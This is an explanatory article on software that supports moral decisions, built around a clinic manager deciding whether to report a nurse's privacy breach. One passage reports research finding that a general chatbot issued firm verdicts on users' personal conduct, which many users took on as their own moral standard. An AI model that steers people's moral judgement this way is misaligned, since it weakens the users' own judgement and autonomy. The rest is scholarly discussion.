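# Ethical decision support systems: automating moral judgement or preserving the human ability to make it

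## What ethical decision support systems are and why they divide opinion

An ethical decision support system is software that helps a person decide what is right in a particular case. Some are purpose-built for managers, engineers or hospital staff, while others are general chatbots that people turn to with moral questions. A system may recommend an answer or only organise the user's own thinking, and researchers disagree about which kind to build, or whether to build either.

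A clinic manager, for example, sees in the access logs that a nurse has opened a neighbour's medical file without a medical reason. The nurse admits it, explains that she was worried about him and promises not to do it again. Clinic policy requires managers to report "serious" breaches but does not define "serious". The nurse could lose her job if the manager reports her. The neighbour does not know that she opened his file.

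An answer-giving system recommends courses of action or ranks them as morally better or worse. Given these facts, it would return something like this list: report the breach to the privacy officer (recommended), give the nurse a week to report herself (acceptable), do nothing (not recommended). It might give a one-line reason under each option, such as the neighbour's right to know.

A process-guiding system leads users through their own ethical analysis without telling them what to conclude. Its screen would start nearly empty, with a field for naming everyone the decision affects. The manager might think to add the clinic's other patients, or the staff who would have to cover the nurse's shifts. The manager would then fill in what each of them stands to lose, and use a grid to work out how each option would change that. The manager would finish with several pages of notes.

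This distinction follows Poszler and Lange (2024), who describe outcome-oriented and process-oriented navigation in *The impact of intelligent decision-support systems on humans' ethical decision-making*. Working examples of both exist. *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making* presents an algorithm that advises on moral dilemmas in medical institutions. Its developers trained it on clinical cases and built it around three principles of medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm and respecting the patient's autonomy. At the other extreme, the thesis *Let us be philosophers!* describes a tool that suggests no principles, cites no model cases and makes no moral claims. It only stimulates reflection and blocks automatic impulses, and the thesis concedes that a newcomer may find it pointless.

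Real systems do not always fall clearly on one side. *Navigating the Maze* describes a web tool for managers. A team at a UK business school developed it and tried it out in 2010 and 2011 with staff of a bank and an oil company. The user works through a branching series of questions based on ten ethical "frames", including conscience, legality and utility. In one worked example, a bank is considering sponsoring a football team in a country where a minister has a doubtful reputation. The questions include whether the payment would give the user a guilty conscience, whether it would produce more pleasure than pain overall, and whether the user has limited the harm to those who lose out.

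The tool also records how confident users are in their answers. A low score leads to advice to go through the maze again, and a high one to a reminder that the decision is the user's own responsibility. All this is process guidance. But the last screen carries a suggestion about whether to go ahead. The designers describe the tool as offering ethical frames without imposing a "right" answer, which sits awkwardly with that ending. (One tester at the oil company wondered whether it would work for a whistleblower's dilemma, which is close to what the clinic manager faces.)

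### Support, as against a machine that decides alone

"Decision support system" is an older and broader term for any software that supplies information, structure or recommendations to a person who makes the decision, whether about stock levels, cancer treatment or factory sites. Typically, no formula fully settles these problems, so a person stays in charge.

That last feature separates ethical decision support from machine ethics, the field that tries to build machines able to act ethically on their own. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, surveyed 48 such machines. They borrow a scale from the philosopher James Moor:

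- An ethical-impact agent merely has moral effects, like an assembly robot that displaces a worker.
- An implicit ethical agent has safety in its design, like an autopilot.
- An explicit ethical agent has ethical premises in its program and uses them to reach decisions.
- A full ethical agent can also justify its judgements, and so far only humans count.

An answer-giving system may contain the same ethical reasoning as an explicit ethical agent, but a person reads its output and then acts or does not.

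This matters most where people disagree about what is right. Some writers in machine ethics hold that a machine should not act alone in such cases. Tolmeijer and colleagues object that holding the machine back also has moral consequences. They argue that if self-driving cars are kept off the road until everyone agrees on their ethics, people will die in accidents that the cars could have prevented. Decision support seems to avoid this dispute because a human makes the final decision, but how much that matters depends on how much of the work the machine has already done.

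Engineers call this the level of automation. For the clinic manager, four levels might look like this:

1. The software displays the access log and the text of the policy.
2. It flags the nurse's entry as unusual and brings up similar cases from the past.
3. It recommends reporting the breach, and the manager accepts or rejects the recommendation.
4. It files the report automatically unless the manager cancels within a day.

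The first three are decision support, and the fourth only just qualifies because a human can still stop it. A single number is also too crude to describe most systems, because a machine can do a lot of one part of a task and little of another. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore divide what a machine can take over into four functions, which are acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A process-guiding system may automate a fair amount of the analysis, for instance by keeping track of forty conflicting interests, but none of the selection. They also point out that automation changes what the human does as well as replacing some of it. A manager with a recommendation on the screen, for example, has to check an answer instead of finding one.

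### What a person does when making a moral decision

The psychologist James Rest's 1986 model divides moral decision-making into four steps, which helps show what software could take over. The first is moral awareness, recognising that there is an ethical issue. The manager could treat the log entry as an IT matter and never recognise it as an ethical one. In moral reasoning, the person picks out the morally relevant facts, weighs them and applies principles. Moral intent is the resolve to put the moral concern ahead of others, such as not wanting to lose a good nurse in a short-staffed month. The last step is moral behaviour, where the manager writes the report or finds a reason to leave it until Monday. Rest treated these as separate accomplishments, so someone can reason well and still fail at another step.

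Both screens in the clinic example mainly support reasoning, one by weighing the considerations for the manager and the other by getting the manager to weigh them. Awareness is harder to support, because the manager has to suspect a moral problem before opening the software. Lack of awareness is also a common problem, according to Laaksoharju and Kavathatzopoulos in *Can Micro World Simulations Assess and Stimulate Ethical Competence?*. They observe that organisations' policies and rules of thumb do not always fit the problem, but that more often the person does not notice that the case raises an ethical issue.

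In Rest's model, people reason their way to a judgement. Later psychologists gave intuition a much larger role. Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, proposed that people usually judge first, quickly and by intuition, and construct their reasoning afterwards. On this account, a manager who concludes after long thought that the nurse deserves a second chance may simply like the nurse. It is unclear whether software that prompts users to list reasons and affected people would weaken the influence of their first reaction or help them write better excuses for it.

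Ethical sense is a person's ability to notice that a situation raises a moral question, see what matters in it and judge it for themselves. It includes Rest's awareness and reasoning, and also trained intuition, since an experienced manager may feel that something is wrong before being able to explain what. It excludes intent and behaviour, because a manager can see that a report is due and still lack the nerve to write it.

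The words "for themselves" in that definition go back to the contrast that Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg, two psychologists of moral development, drew between autonomous and heteronomous reasoning. People reason autonomously when they work a moral problem out for themselves, and heteronomously when they settle it by authority, habit or first reaction. The difference is in how they reach an answer, so both kinds of reasoning can lead to the same one. For example, if one manager reports the nurse because head office likes everything reported, and another does so because of what the neighbour is owed, only the second has reasoned autonomously.

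In *Computer Aided Ethical IT Systems Design*, Kavathatzopoulos and Laaksoharju treat the tension between the two as the basis of competent ethical problem solving and want tools that promote the one and hinder the other. Similarly, Uppsala University's *Ethical Competence for Decision Makers and Organizations*, the page of a project that began in 2007, defines ethical competence by how well a person's problem solving functions, regardless of any view about what is right. This definition seems to allow a highly competent person to reach a terrible conclusion.

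Poszler and Lange call a system that gives answers heteronomous if programmers chose its moral criteria, and participatory if users set the criteria themselves. One example of a heteronomous system is a hospital tool that allocates scarce resources on the principle of "sickest first".

### From investment models to chatbots

Ethics entered decision support through models built for other purposes. McCosh (1996), in *Ethical imperatives in Decision Support Systems design*, complained that designers attended only to the arithmetic and user satisfaction, when some systems also needed to give "morally sound" answers.

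McCosh had looked at 45 cash-flow calculations in eight companies, of the kind that firms use to decide whether to move a factory abroad. They typically left out the cost of closing the old plant decently, which meant finding new work for the staff, attracting other employers to the town and posting a good manager there to help. Many firms ended up paying for these things anyway, so leaving them out had biased the decision towards moving. In the one case where McCosh could get figures, adding the missing costs cut the project's net present value (its future cash flows in today's money) from about a quarter of the cost of the machinery to zero. Models for mines and forests similarly left out the cost of restoring the land, because they covered too few years. For forestry, McCosh proposed a fixed rule that the model should cover the time the trees take to grow plus five years.

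The user of a model like this may never face a moral question, because the designer has already dealt with it by choosing what to count and over what period. Courtney, Chae and colleagues (2005) treated this as an ethical problem in itself, arguing that anyone who designs a decision support system imposes order on other people's behaviour.

Meanwhile, others had started building tools specifically for ethical questions, several of which Kavathatzopoulos and Laaksoharju describe. Paramedic Ethics (1992), for computer professionals, began with the decision maker's obligations and worked towards a compromise that the parties might have negotiated. SoDIS (2002) had software developers gather background on a project and then answer questions about known causes of ethical problems. ETHOS (2004) could be used for any subject and had users score their options according to ethical theories. A 2008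 system for business leaders also proposed solutions. The Uppsala researchers instead built EthXpert, which has users map the interests of everyone involved and reach their own conclusion. By about 2010, both kinds of system existed, though mostly in research groups and classrooms.

General chatbots expanded the scale of ethical decision support. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) drew on a million conversations with the company's chatbot from March and April 2026. About 6% of the roughly 639,000 conversations left after filtering for unique users came from people asking what they should do in their own lives. Ethics was only one of nine categories for these conversations, and health, careers, relationships and money made up 76% of them. This breakdown probably understates the moral content, since each conversation was counted only under its most prominent topic.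 A question about leaving a sick partner, for example, would likely be counted under relationships.

Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) found that 27% of adult internet users in the United States had used a chatbot for some social, emotional or personal purpose in the previous six months, a broad category that includes amusement. Of these, 53% agreed that they turn to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people, or about one in seven adult internet users. Among the 121 participants in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 45% asked a chatbot for advice on personal decisions or dilemmas at least a few times a week and 12% never did. That group was small and favourable towards chatbots, so the first source is a better guide to the public.

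*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real conversations and shows how far such advice can go. In one pattern, users repeatedly asked whether they were doing the right thing about spending, dating, drinking or work, sometimes over more than 200 exchanges. The chatbot firmly told them what they "should" and "must" do, and many users accepted these verdicts and adopted its moral language as their own standard. A general chatbot can therefore serve as an answer-giving system even if nobody designed it as one. It could as easily serve as the other kind. The same model might give the clinic manager a verdict or a list of questions, depending on how the request is worded and how the company trained the model.

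### The three positions

When people make moral decisions, they commonly miss the issue, forget someone the decision affects, or go with a first reaction and defend it. A system with good answers could prevent many of these mistakes, which would help both the people deciding and those affected by their decisions. But people may need to keep making moral decisions to stay able to make them. The IEAI, a research institute for AI ethics at the Technical University of Munich, warns that habitually outsourcing such decisions could weaken the human capacity for ethical reflection in the long term.

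One camp wants to build systems that answer moral questions. In 2015, the philosophers Julian Savulescu and Hannah Maslen proposed an "artificial moral advisor" that would give users concrete moral advice based on criteria the users had set. A second camp, which includes the Uppsala group, wants systems that make users think and deliberately withhold a verdict. Both camps agree that software can improve moral decision-making, but they disagree about whether it should improve the decision itself or the person making it.

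The third position is to keep moral judgement out of machines. It draws on the philosopher Shannon Vallor's worry that moral skill, like other skills, fades or never forms without practice. This position still allows computers in the clinic. On this view, the manager can use software to find out who opened which file and what privacy law requires, but should then make the moral judgement alone or with other people.

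## Where ethical problem solving and efficient automation conflict

How much of a moral decision a machine should take over depends partly on how well moral decisions suit automation. Payroll suits it almost perfectly. Tax law and employment contracts define the task, the inputs are hours, pay rates and tax codes, and the correct answer is exact to the cent. The same hours produce the same pay every month. The program finishes in seconds, and the clerk who runs it hardly has to think. The clinic manager's decision about the nurse who opened her neighbour's file differs from payroll in all these respects.

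| What makes automation efficient | Payroll | The clinic manager's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Closed specification | Law and contracts define the task in advance | The manager has to notice a moral problem in the access log and work out what it is |
| Fixed inputs | Hours, rates, tax codes | Almost anything could matter, including facts that nobody wrote down |
| Measurable goal | Correct net pay | The neighbour's privacy and the nurse's job have no common unit |
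| Repeatability | An auditor can check a sample of payslips against the rules | People disagree about the right answer, so nobody can count the errors |
| Speed | Staff complain about a wrong payslip within days | The manager may never learn whether the decision was a good one |
| Little effort from the user | The clerk need not understand the calculation | The manager has to stand behind the decision and justify it to the nurse |

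Repeatability and speed are only advantages if someone catches the mistakes. A faulty payroll program underpays everyone in the same way, and somebody complains by the end of the month. A program with a moral fault would also treat everyone in the same wrong way, but the people it wronged might never find out, just as the neighbour does not know that anybody opened his file.

### A worked example

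Suppose the clinic buys a program that ranks options by a weighted score. Option A is to only warn the nurse, and option B is to report the breach. The manager scores both from 0 to 10 on benefit, fairness and promise-keeping. A warning does more good overall because the clinic keeps a capable nurse, but it is unfair to a receptionist whom the clinic reported for the same thing last year. The options score similarly on promise-keeping because the clinic has promised privacy to its patients and leniency to staff who own up.

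| | Benefit | Fairness | Promise-keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: warn the nurse | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| B: report the breach | 5 | 8 | 6 |

The program multiplies each score by the weight of its value and adds up the results. With weights of 0.5 for benefit, 0.3 for fairness and 0.2 for promise-keeping:

- A = 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 5 = 5.9
- B = 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 6.1

The program recommends reporting. If the manager changes the weights to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, A scores 6.4 and B scores 5.8, and the program recommends a warning. With promise-keeping fixed at 0.2, the recommendation changes once the weight on benefit exceeds 0.525. The nurse's job therefore depends on whether benefit deserves half the total weight or slightly more, and the manager could not settle that by learning more facts about the case.

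Nobody listed a housebound patient whom this nurse visits every week and who lets nobody else change his dressings. He will suffer if she loses her job, so the manager lowers the benefit of reporting from 5 to 4. Under the original weights, B drops to 5.6 and the warning ranks first with 5.9. The arithmetic was correct both times, but the program could not detect that the patient was missing.

Slavkovik (2022), in *Automating Moral Reasoning*, divides decision-making into four steps: identifying the problem, working out the objectives and preferences that apply, finding the constraints and the options, and choosing. For most computational agents, people supply the first two steps as data, and often the options as well. That leaves the machine with the choice. In the clinic example, the manager or the software vendor had already settled all of the following before the program started:

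- that the log entry called for a decision at all
- that there were two options, and that asking the neighbour what he wanted was not one of them
- whose interests counted, and under which three headings
- the six scores and the three weights
- that a gain on one value can make up for a loss on another

The last of these is easy to miss. A third option might be to falsify the log so that the breach never comes to light. This might score 10 for benefit and 0 for the other two criteria. With the second set of weights, it would get 6.0 and rank above reporting. A programmer could add a rule against falsifying records, but that would be another moral decision made by a person in advance.

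The machine did the multiplication and ranking. It could also have found the 0.525, which is probably the most useful number in the example, because the manager can see from it that the recommendation depends on a judgement that could easily have been different.

### Exactness, wicked problems and particularism

The scores of 6.1 and 5.9 are guesses, so the gap between them is less precise than it looks. In Book 1 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle writes that an educated person expects only as much precision as the subject allows. It would be foolish to accept a merely plausible argument from a mathematician, or to demand strict proof from an orator. In ethics, he thinks, conclusions hold only for the most part. This is a good reason to distrust scores given to a decimal place, but a weaker reason to distrust machines, since a program could report that the two options are too close to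 call, and statistical software routinely works with generalizations that have exceptions.

Rittel and Webber (1973) went further in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*. They called the problems of social policy "wicked", in contrast to the "tame" problems of science, because nobody can describe them definitively. They argued that a society with many views of the good has no objective definition of equity, and that its policies cannot be correct or false. They also argued that it makes no sense to talk about an optimal solution without first imposing severe qualifications.

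The weights in the clinic program are qualifications of this kind. There is an optimal answer only after the manager enters 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. But Rittel and Webber were writing about large public problems, and the manager's problem is smaller and partly tame. There is a definite answer to whether the nurse had a medical reason to open the file, and usually to what privacy law requires. Automating those parts raises no philosophical problem.

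Moral particularists doubt that morality rests on principles. Their best-known argument, from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, is that whether a fact counts for or against an act depends on the context. For example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) explains, the fact that a remark would be funny can be a reason to make it, a reason not to make it, or neither. Similarly, the nurse's worry about her neighbour seems to count in her favour, but it would make the breach worse if he had asked her months ago to stop checking up on him. A program that always adds points for "acted out of concern" would wrongly count the worry in her favour in that second case.

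Generalists, who think that morality rests on principles, reply that the effects of context may follow rules too. Kant, on one reading, thought that a person's happiness counts in favour of an action only if pursuing it is consistent with the moral law. A programmer could write that as a condition. Particularists suspect that the list of such conditions would never end. Some generalists answer that it must end, because otherwise nobody could reliably judge a new case, and experienced people evidently can. The dispute is still open, and it matters a great deal for software that works from explicit rules, though less for other software.

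### Ethics as something people do

In *Can Machines Make Ethical Decisions?*, Kavathatzopoulos and Asai (2013) object to automated answers. They argue that ethics is about how someone chooses, which is separate from what they choose. People call sunshine good and rain bad, for example, but nobody considers the weather moral or immoral, because it has no choice. They also think that there are always good arguments for opposing moral positions, so a support tool has no fixed standard for calling an answer correct. For this reason, they prefer tools that guide the process of deciding.

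The weather example shows that ethics requires choice, but it does not show that only the manner of choosing matters, because a careful process can still end in a cruel decision. Kavathatzopoulos and Asai accept that a system could run on criteria programmed in advance, as long as its designers reached those criteria by autonomous reasoning. In that case the designers have done the careful thinking, but they are not the ones facing the nurse.

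In *Taking Turing by surprise?*, the legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix (2018) gives another reason to care about the process, based on what ethical expertise is. Delacroix starts from Socrates, who held that virtue cannot be taught the way carpentry is, because at its core is a correct sense of what one does not know. The paper adds a more recent account, influenced by the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, in which ethical experts stay open to being "called into question" by other people. This makes ethics unlike most skills, such as carpentry, where no longer having to think about the saw is a sign of improvement. Delacroix quotes the writer G. K. Chesterton, who thought judges and policemen were neither wicked nor stupid, but had become so used to their work that they no longer saw the prisoner, only the usual man in the usual place.

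If this is right, practice can make people worse at ethics as well as better. Delacroix thinks people need habits, which give them most of their values and their sense of how the world works. But habits also make them less likely to notice when a case is unusual. Automation is attractive for work that has become routine, so it may spread furthest where people have already stopped looking for unusual cases.

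Delacroix also regards ethics as a work in progress, with no final answer to how people should live. The norms that people start from keep changing, partly because of how other people have dealt with earlier cases. A specification records those norms only as they are when someone writes it. A system could instead infer values from people's behaviour and update them as the behaviour changes, but Delacroix argues that this would mostly reinforce the status quo, because such a system is unlikely to detect the significance of an isolated act of civil disobedience.

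Delacroix still accepts decision support. People need authorities to simplify their practical reasoning, and she thinks that is fine up to a point. She wants systems that regularly jolt their users, for instance with short videos that make a doctor or lawyer see a case from the other side. In *Beyond Quantification* (2026), a Real World Data Science interview, she accepts using AI to save professionals time, provided it does not undermine their judgement.

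*Beyond Quantification* (Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind that interview, deals with uncertainty. Doctors can put a number on some of their doubts, such as a 70% chance that an infection is bacterial, and more tests would improve that number. The paper contrasts this with a patient who keeps coming back with vague, shifting complaints that might point to abuse at home. The doctor has to decide whether to ask directly, given that disclosure carries its own risks, and what to write in the patient's notes. Delacroix and colleagues argue that no percentage fits these questions, because people can legitimately interpret the same situation in several ways and because human values are unfinished. They would prefer software that suggests looking at the family situation and giving the patient more time to talk.

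This seems right about the decision but slightly too dismissive of the probability estimate. Whether someone at home is hurting the patient is a question of fact, and a good estimate of how likely it is would help any doctor deciding what to do. The estimate misleads only if the doctor or the software treats it as the answer to the other questions.

### How much computing ethics takes

In computing, efficiency also refers to how many steps a computer needs to solve a problem. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, worked out how this number grows with the size of a moral problem. Scoring single actions takes few steps. For *n* actions and *i* values, the computer looks up *n* × *i* numbers, which is six in the clinic example. This assumes that values add up and that the computer is given the value of every outcome, so it does not have to predict anything.

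Evaluating combinations of actions takes much more computation than evaluating single actions. The manager could warn the nurse, tell the neighbour and restrict access to the records, and the combined effect may be better or worse than the sum of the separate effects. To be sure of finding the best plan, the computer has to check every combination, and *n* actions allow 2ⁿ − 1 of them. Order may matter too, since telling the neighbour before speaking to the nurse is not the same as telling him afterwards. The count then grows with *n* factorial, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to *n*.

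Four possible actions can be combined in 15 ways, or 64 if order matters. With thirty actions, there are more than a billion combinations, and the number of ordered plans has 33 digits. Even ignoring order, a computer that checked a billion plans per second would need 13 days for fifty actions and about 37 years for sixty. (Stenseke mistakenly gives 37 billion years for sixty.) A faster computer hardly helps, because each additional action doubles the work. Limiting plans to two actions requires much less computation, because the work then grows only with the square of the number of possible actions.

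Stenseke surveys many other parts of moral reasoning, including predicting consequences, anticipating what other people will do and checking whether rules are consistent. Most face similar limits, and some are problems that no algorithm can solve in general. Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because most of the limits apply to exact answers in the worst case. A manager with four possible actions faces only 64 plans. People cannot check a billion plans either, so the result is no reason to prefer a person to a machine. The more interesting problem arises when the computer gives an approximate answer. Stenseke imagines a dilemma in which the best solution has a moral value of 100 and the best approximation has a value of 50. Someone then has to decide whether 50 is good enough, which is itself a moral question.

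In *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, Stenseke and Balkenius ran an experiment on a much simpler problem. They simulated ten situations, assigned each possible action a random value between −40 and +40, and had three algorithms make 300 decisions each. The first algorithm tried every action and then kept choosing the best. The second repeated any action that had turned out well enough, which was faster but often missed the best one. The third searched for the best action and then saved it as a rule, "if situation X, do action Y". Its results were as good as the first algorithm's and took a twentieth of the time.

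Rules are therefore a good way to save effort, which may be part of why people have them. But the algorithms learned what actions were worth by trying them, including harmful ones, in a simulation that scored each attempt. A manager cannot report one nurse and excuse another as an experiment, and neither choice would produce a score. Earlier theoretical work is also inconsistent on how much effort rules save. Stenseke and Balkenius cite a 2005 analysis in which judging by rules and judging by consequences both take exponential time in the worst case, and a 2020 analysis in which some rule-based judgements are quick to compute and utilitarian ones are very hard. They add that all this may matter little in practice, because the moral calculation in something like a self-driving car could be tiny compared with what its sensors and training require.

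### Three replies

Many moral decisions are routine. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), a defence of machine ethics, argues that it is unfair to reject the whole field because people disagree about certain extreme dilemmas, and attributes this mistake partly to the assumption that every ethical decision is a matter of life and death. If a clinic employee searches the patient records for an ex-wife's new address, practically everyone will agree on what the manager should do, so a program that automatically reports such cases doesn't prevent a debate that anyone wanted to have.

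This reply works for a large share of cases, but someone has to sort the routine cases from the others. A program that only checks whether staff had a medical reason to open a file would treat the nurse's case as routine. It could pass unusual cases to a person, but the log may not record what makes a case unusual, as with the housebound patient. Automation is often unreliable outside the conditions its designers planned for, in weapons and medicine as well as in ethics.

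People simplify moral problems too. Kavathatzopoulos and Asai admit that people very often decide by emotion or reflex even when they are capable of thinking the problem through, so it is fairer to compare software with a real decision maker, such as a tired manager, than with an ideal thinker. Simplifying is also not always a fault. Consequentialists often distinguish the standard that makes an action right from the guide people should follow day to day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to the stock market, where buying low and selling high defines success but diversifying is the more useful advice. A machine could follow a sensible guide as well as a person could, and probably with fewer lapses.

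Automation still spreads mistakes more widely. A hundred managers will simplify in different ways, and some will notice the others' mistakes. If a hundred clinics use the same program, they all make the same mistake, and nobody has a different result to compare it with.

The last reply is that models can learn from examples and need no explicit rules. This greatly weakens the arguments about exactness and principles. Particularism might even favour such models. Some particularists compare moral knowledge to perception: through experience, people develop a sensitivity to what a situation calls for, without deducing it from a principle. This describes what a neural network gets from its training fairly well. Philosophers on both sides also typically accept that two cases cannot differ morally unless they differ in some other way. If so, some pattern connects the facts of a case to the right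 verdict, even if it is too messy for anyone to write down, and a model might learn to approximate it.

Slavkovik wrote in 2022 that machine ethics hardly used deep learning because it lacked reliable examples of right and wrong. Developers have since trained chatbots on huge amounts of human writing, so quantity is no longer the problem. Given a description of the case, a chatbot can also do much of what the manager had to do by hand in the worked example, including listing the people affected, suggesting more options and proposing weights.

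But a model cannot learn without some measure of success, and the measure has to come from somewhere. Delacroix notes that people determine both the task and the performance measure in machine learning. Stenseke draws the consequence that a moral learning system presupposes an answer to the very question it is supposed to help with. Whoever selects the examples or rates the model's answers has influenced the weights, although nobody can read them off the screen as the manager could read off 0.5 and 0.3. (Parents also choose the examples from which their children learn, so this is hardly unique to machines.)

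Testing the result is difficult for the same reason. Slavkovik writes that two agents may choose differently because they interpret a situation differently, which makes it hard to claim that one choice is moral and the other is not. One proposed test compares a machine's answers with those of a moral philosopher or another expert, but it leaves open which philosopher to use.

### Obstacles in principle and mere difficulties

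Noticing and framing a problem is difficult to automate. Slavkovik describes awareness of a situation as a hard problem in AI, but nothing rules it out, and managers often fail at it too. It is also difficult to list everything a decision should take into account. No person ever completes that list, and software may be better than a busy manager at suggesting who is missing. Slow feedback is another difficulty, but it has little to do with computers. The clinic could check a year later what became of the nurse, the neighbour and the housebound patient, whether a person or software made the decision.

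Without a common unit for benefit and fairness, a calculation can apply weights to them and show how much depends on those weights, but it cannot, in principle, justify them. A manager who decides without a computer also has to weigh benefit against fairness, though usually without describing it that way. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Delacroix criticises, has suggested that a superintelligence might understand moral rightness better than humans do. If correct weights exist, a machine could conceivably discover them, but people would still need some way to tell that it had.

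A case lacks an agreed test only as long as people disagree about it. Almost everyone gives the same answer about the employee who looked up his ex-wife's address, so that answer can be used to test the software. There is no such test for the nurse's case, and saying that the software is 95% accurate on cases like hers would mean that it agrees with certain people 95% of the time.

Owning a decision conflicts with saving effort almost by definition. If the manager has to work out what is right, software that removes this work also removes what the manager was supposed to do. It is less clear how often the manager has to do this, and nobody would ask for fresh moral reasoning about every log entry. Delacroix expects more of professionals whose clients are vulnerable to them. In *Computer systems fit for the legal profession?*, she argues that better and more accessible legal services do not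 by themselves justify wholesale automation, because lawyers have a specific responsibility towards the people who depend on them.

The manager is similarly responsible to the nurse and the neighbour. If the nurse asks why she is losing her job, telling her that reporting scored 6.1 does not answer her question. Reading out the program's reasons would be better, but the nurse might then ask whether the manager agrees with them.

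## The case for systems that give the answer

People who want software to answer moral questions usually start by arguing that people answer them badly. A manager who decides the nurse's case without a computer may be tired, may like the nurse, and may forget that the clinic reported a receptionist for the same thing last year. A system that had all the facts and applied the manager's own values might treat the nurse more fairly.

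Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) make this argument in detail in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*. They call people "suboptimal information processors, moral judges, and moral agents". People process information badly because they lack time or because emotion interferes. Fearing an outcome, for instance, makes it seem more likely. They judge badly when they depart from their own principles, as when racist intuitions distort the judgements of committed egalitarians. And they often fail to do what they have judged right, sometimes for reasons as mundane as low blood sugar, which a study of married couples linked to aggression.

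Governments do no better. In the 1990s, plague outbreaks in Zaire and India led to military quarantines. HIV, tuberculosis and malaria caused more illness and death but led to none, because familiar diseases frighten people less than sudden ones.

In most of these examples, people fail by their own standards, so the argument does not depend on settling what is right. Someone who wants to recycle a paper cup may not know what it is made of or where the contents of the bin go. Better information would fix this without changing anyone's values. The argument is therefore most convincing where people lack facts, and less convincing in the case of the clinic manager, who already has most of them.

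### The artificial moral advisor

Besides giving advice, the AI that Savulescu and Maslen proposed in *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence* (2015) would monitor the physical and environmental factors affecting people's moral decisions and alert them to their biases. Giubilini and Savulescu developed this into the artificial moral advisor. They compare it to a restaurant app, which takes in information about the city, turns it into a map and shows places that are cheap and nearby. If the user adds that the meat must not come from intensive farms, the app makes the same kind of calculation with a moral criterion in it. (A project in the United States had already released an app like this.)

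The advisor would work in four steps:

1. The user sets the moral criteria, or answers questions about what would be right in various situations so that the software can work out rules from the answers.
2. The software gathers the facts that matter under those criteria.
3. It estimates the consequences of each option.
4. It ranks the options by how well they meet the criteria.

The estimated consequences would determine the ranking for a strict utilitarian, but would be one consideration among several for other users. People who want to be good Catholics but are unsure what that requires could choose a version programmed by a Catholic expert.

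The philosophical model is Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", who knows every non-moral fact, can picture all of them at once, has no stake in the matter, feels no passion and is always consistent. Firth used this figure to explain what moral statements mean. Critics objected that no human fits the description, but Giubilini and Savulescu think software could come closer. Unlike Firth's observer, their advisor gives verdicts that depend on the user's principles. "You ought to go to this restaurant" would mean "if these are your principles, you ought to go to this restaurant". They believe this respects and even strengthens the user's moral autonomy.

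Some of the advice would seem wrong to the person receiving it. A convinced utilitarian might get the answer that she ought to give half her income to charity. Giubilini and Savulescu count this as an advantage, because she would then have to reconsider her views. She might decide that she does owe that much, settle on giving a third, or give up utilitarianism. Philosophers use the term reflective equilibrium for the result of adjusting principles and particular judgements to fit each other. This argument assumes that she treats a surprising answer as a reason to think, but she could also just obey it or ignore it.

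A more serious worry is that the advisor would serve psychopaths and saints equally well. Giubilini and Savulescu would therefore add "moral filters", chosen with the help of moral experts, so that the software never advised anyone to kill or steal. They accept that the software would then be useless in the rare cases where stealing is right, such as to save someone from starving, but point out that the user would be no worse off than without it.

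The filters weaken the claim that the advisor only applies the user's own values. Hardly anyone would object to a filter against murder, but someone would also have to decide whether a filter should stop the clinic manager from keeping the breach secret from the neighbour. Giubilini and Savulescu reply that liberal societies already enforce tolerance and the protection of life on people who disagree. The comparison is fair for minimal rules, although voters can remove a government but could not remove a pool of experts. *Limitations of Computational Morality* also questions whether there is any moral expertise to put into a machine.

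Giubilini and Savulescu concede more about emotions. They think software could, like emotions, draw people's attention to what matters and spare them long calculations. But on one common view, thinking something wrong involves disapproving of it, and the software could not disapprove for the user. Emotions also move people to act on their judgements. For this role, Giubilini and Savulescu suggest sensors that would warn users when their physical state might affect a decision, for example by advising someone with low blood sugar to postpone an argument.

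*Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement* (2017) criticises the 2015 proposal as too weak to guide behaviour. The paper recommends software that presents users with moral arguments drawn from theories such as Kantianism and utilitarianism. Such software would help a user with bad values more, but it would be designed to change the user's mind, which is harder to defend as mere assistance.

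### Reasons for automating some moral decisions

The computer scientist Conitzer, in *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?*, gives seven reasons and discusses the risks of each.

| Reason | Example | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A self-driving car has to brake hard or swerve around an accident | No limit on the harm, because nobody can review the decision in time |
| Scale | Whether to show a sensitive advert to each of millions of users | Limited if people regularly check a sample |
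| Complex optimisation | Matching kidney donors with patients | Limited, because people can compare the result with a human choice |
| Better models of the world | Choosing which new drug to test | Higher, because people may not understand the reasons |
| Transparency of process | Allocating organs or housing by a fixed policy | Allowing people to overrule the system removes much of the benefit, and forbidding it increases the danger |
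| Poor human judgement | Holding back an email that someone writes after a night of drinking | Higher if nobody else can check the decision |
| Cost | Deciding which callers to a health hotline get to speak to a person | Limited if people regularly check a sample |

Speed is a reason for machines to act alone, since nobody has time to read advice during a car accident. Kidney exchanges, in which patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors, are a more relevant example for decision support. Even finding the largest possible number of transplants is a hard computing problem, and maximizing that number may be the wrong goal, because the patients' ages, general health and whether they have dependants might matter too.

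Conitzer argues that software needs a moral standard of its own even if, as a compromise, it only produces a shortlist for a committee to choose from, because there are usually far too many reasonable solutions to list and the shortlist must contain a good one. If so, a person can make the final choice and still leave much of the moral judgement to the software. This objection barely applies to the clinic manager, who has only a few options. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* also uses kidney allocation as its test case and presents AI as a way to avoid ignorance, confusion and bias.

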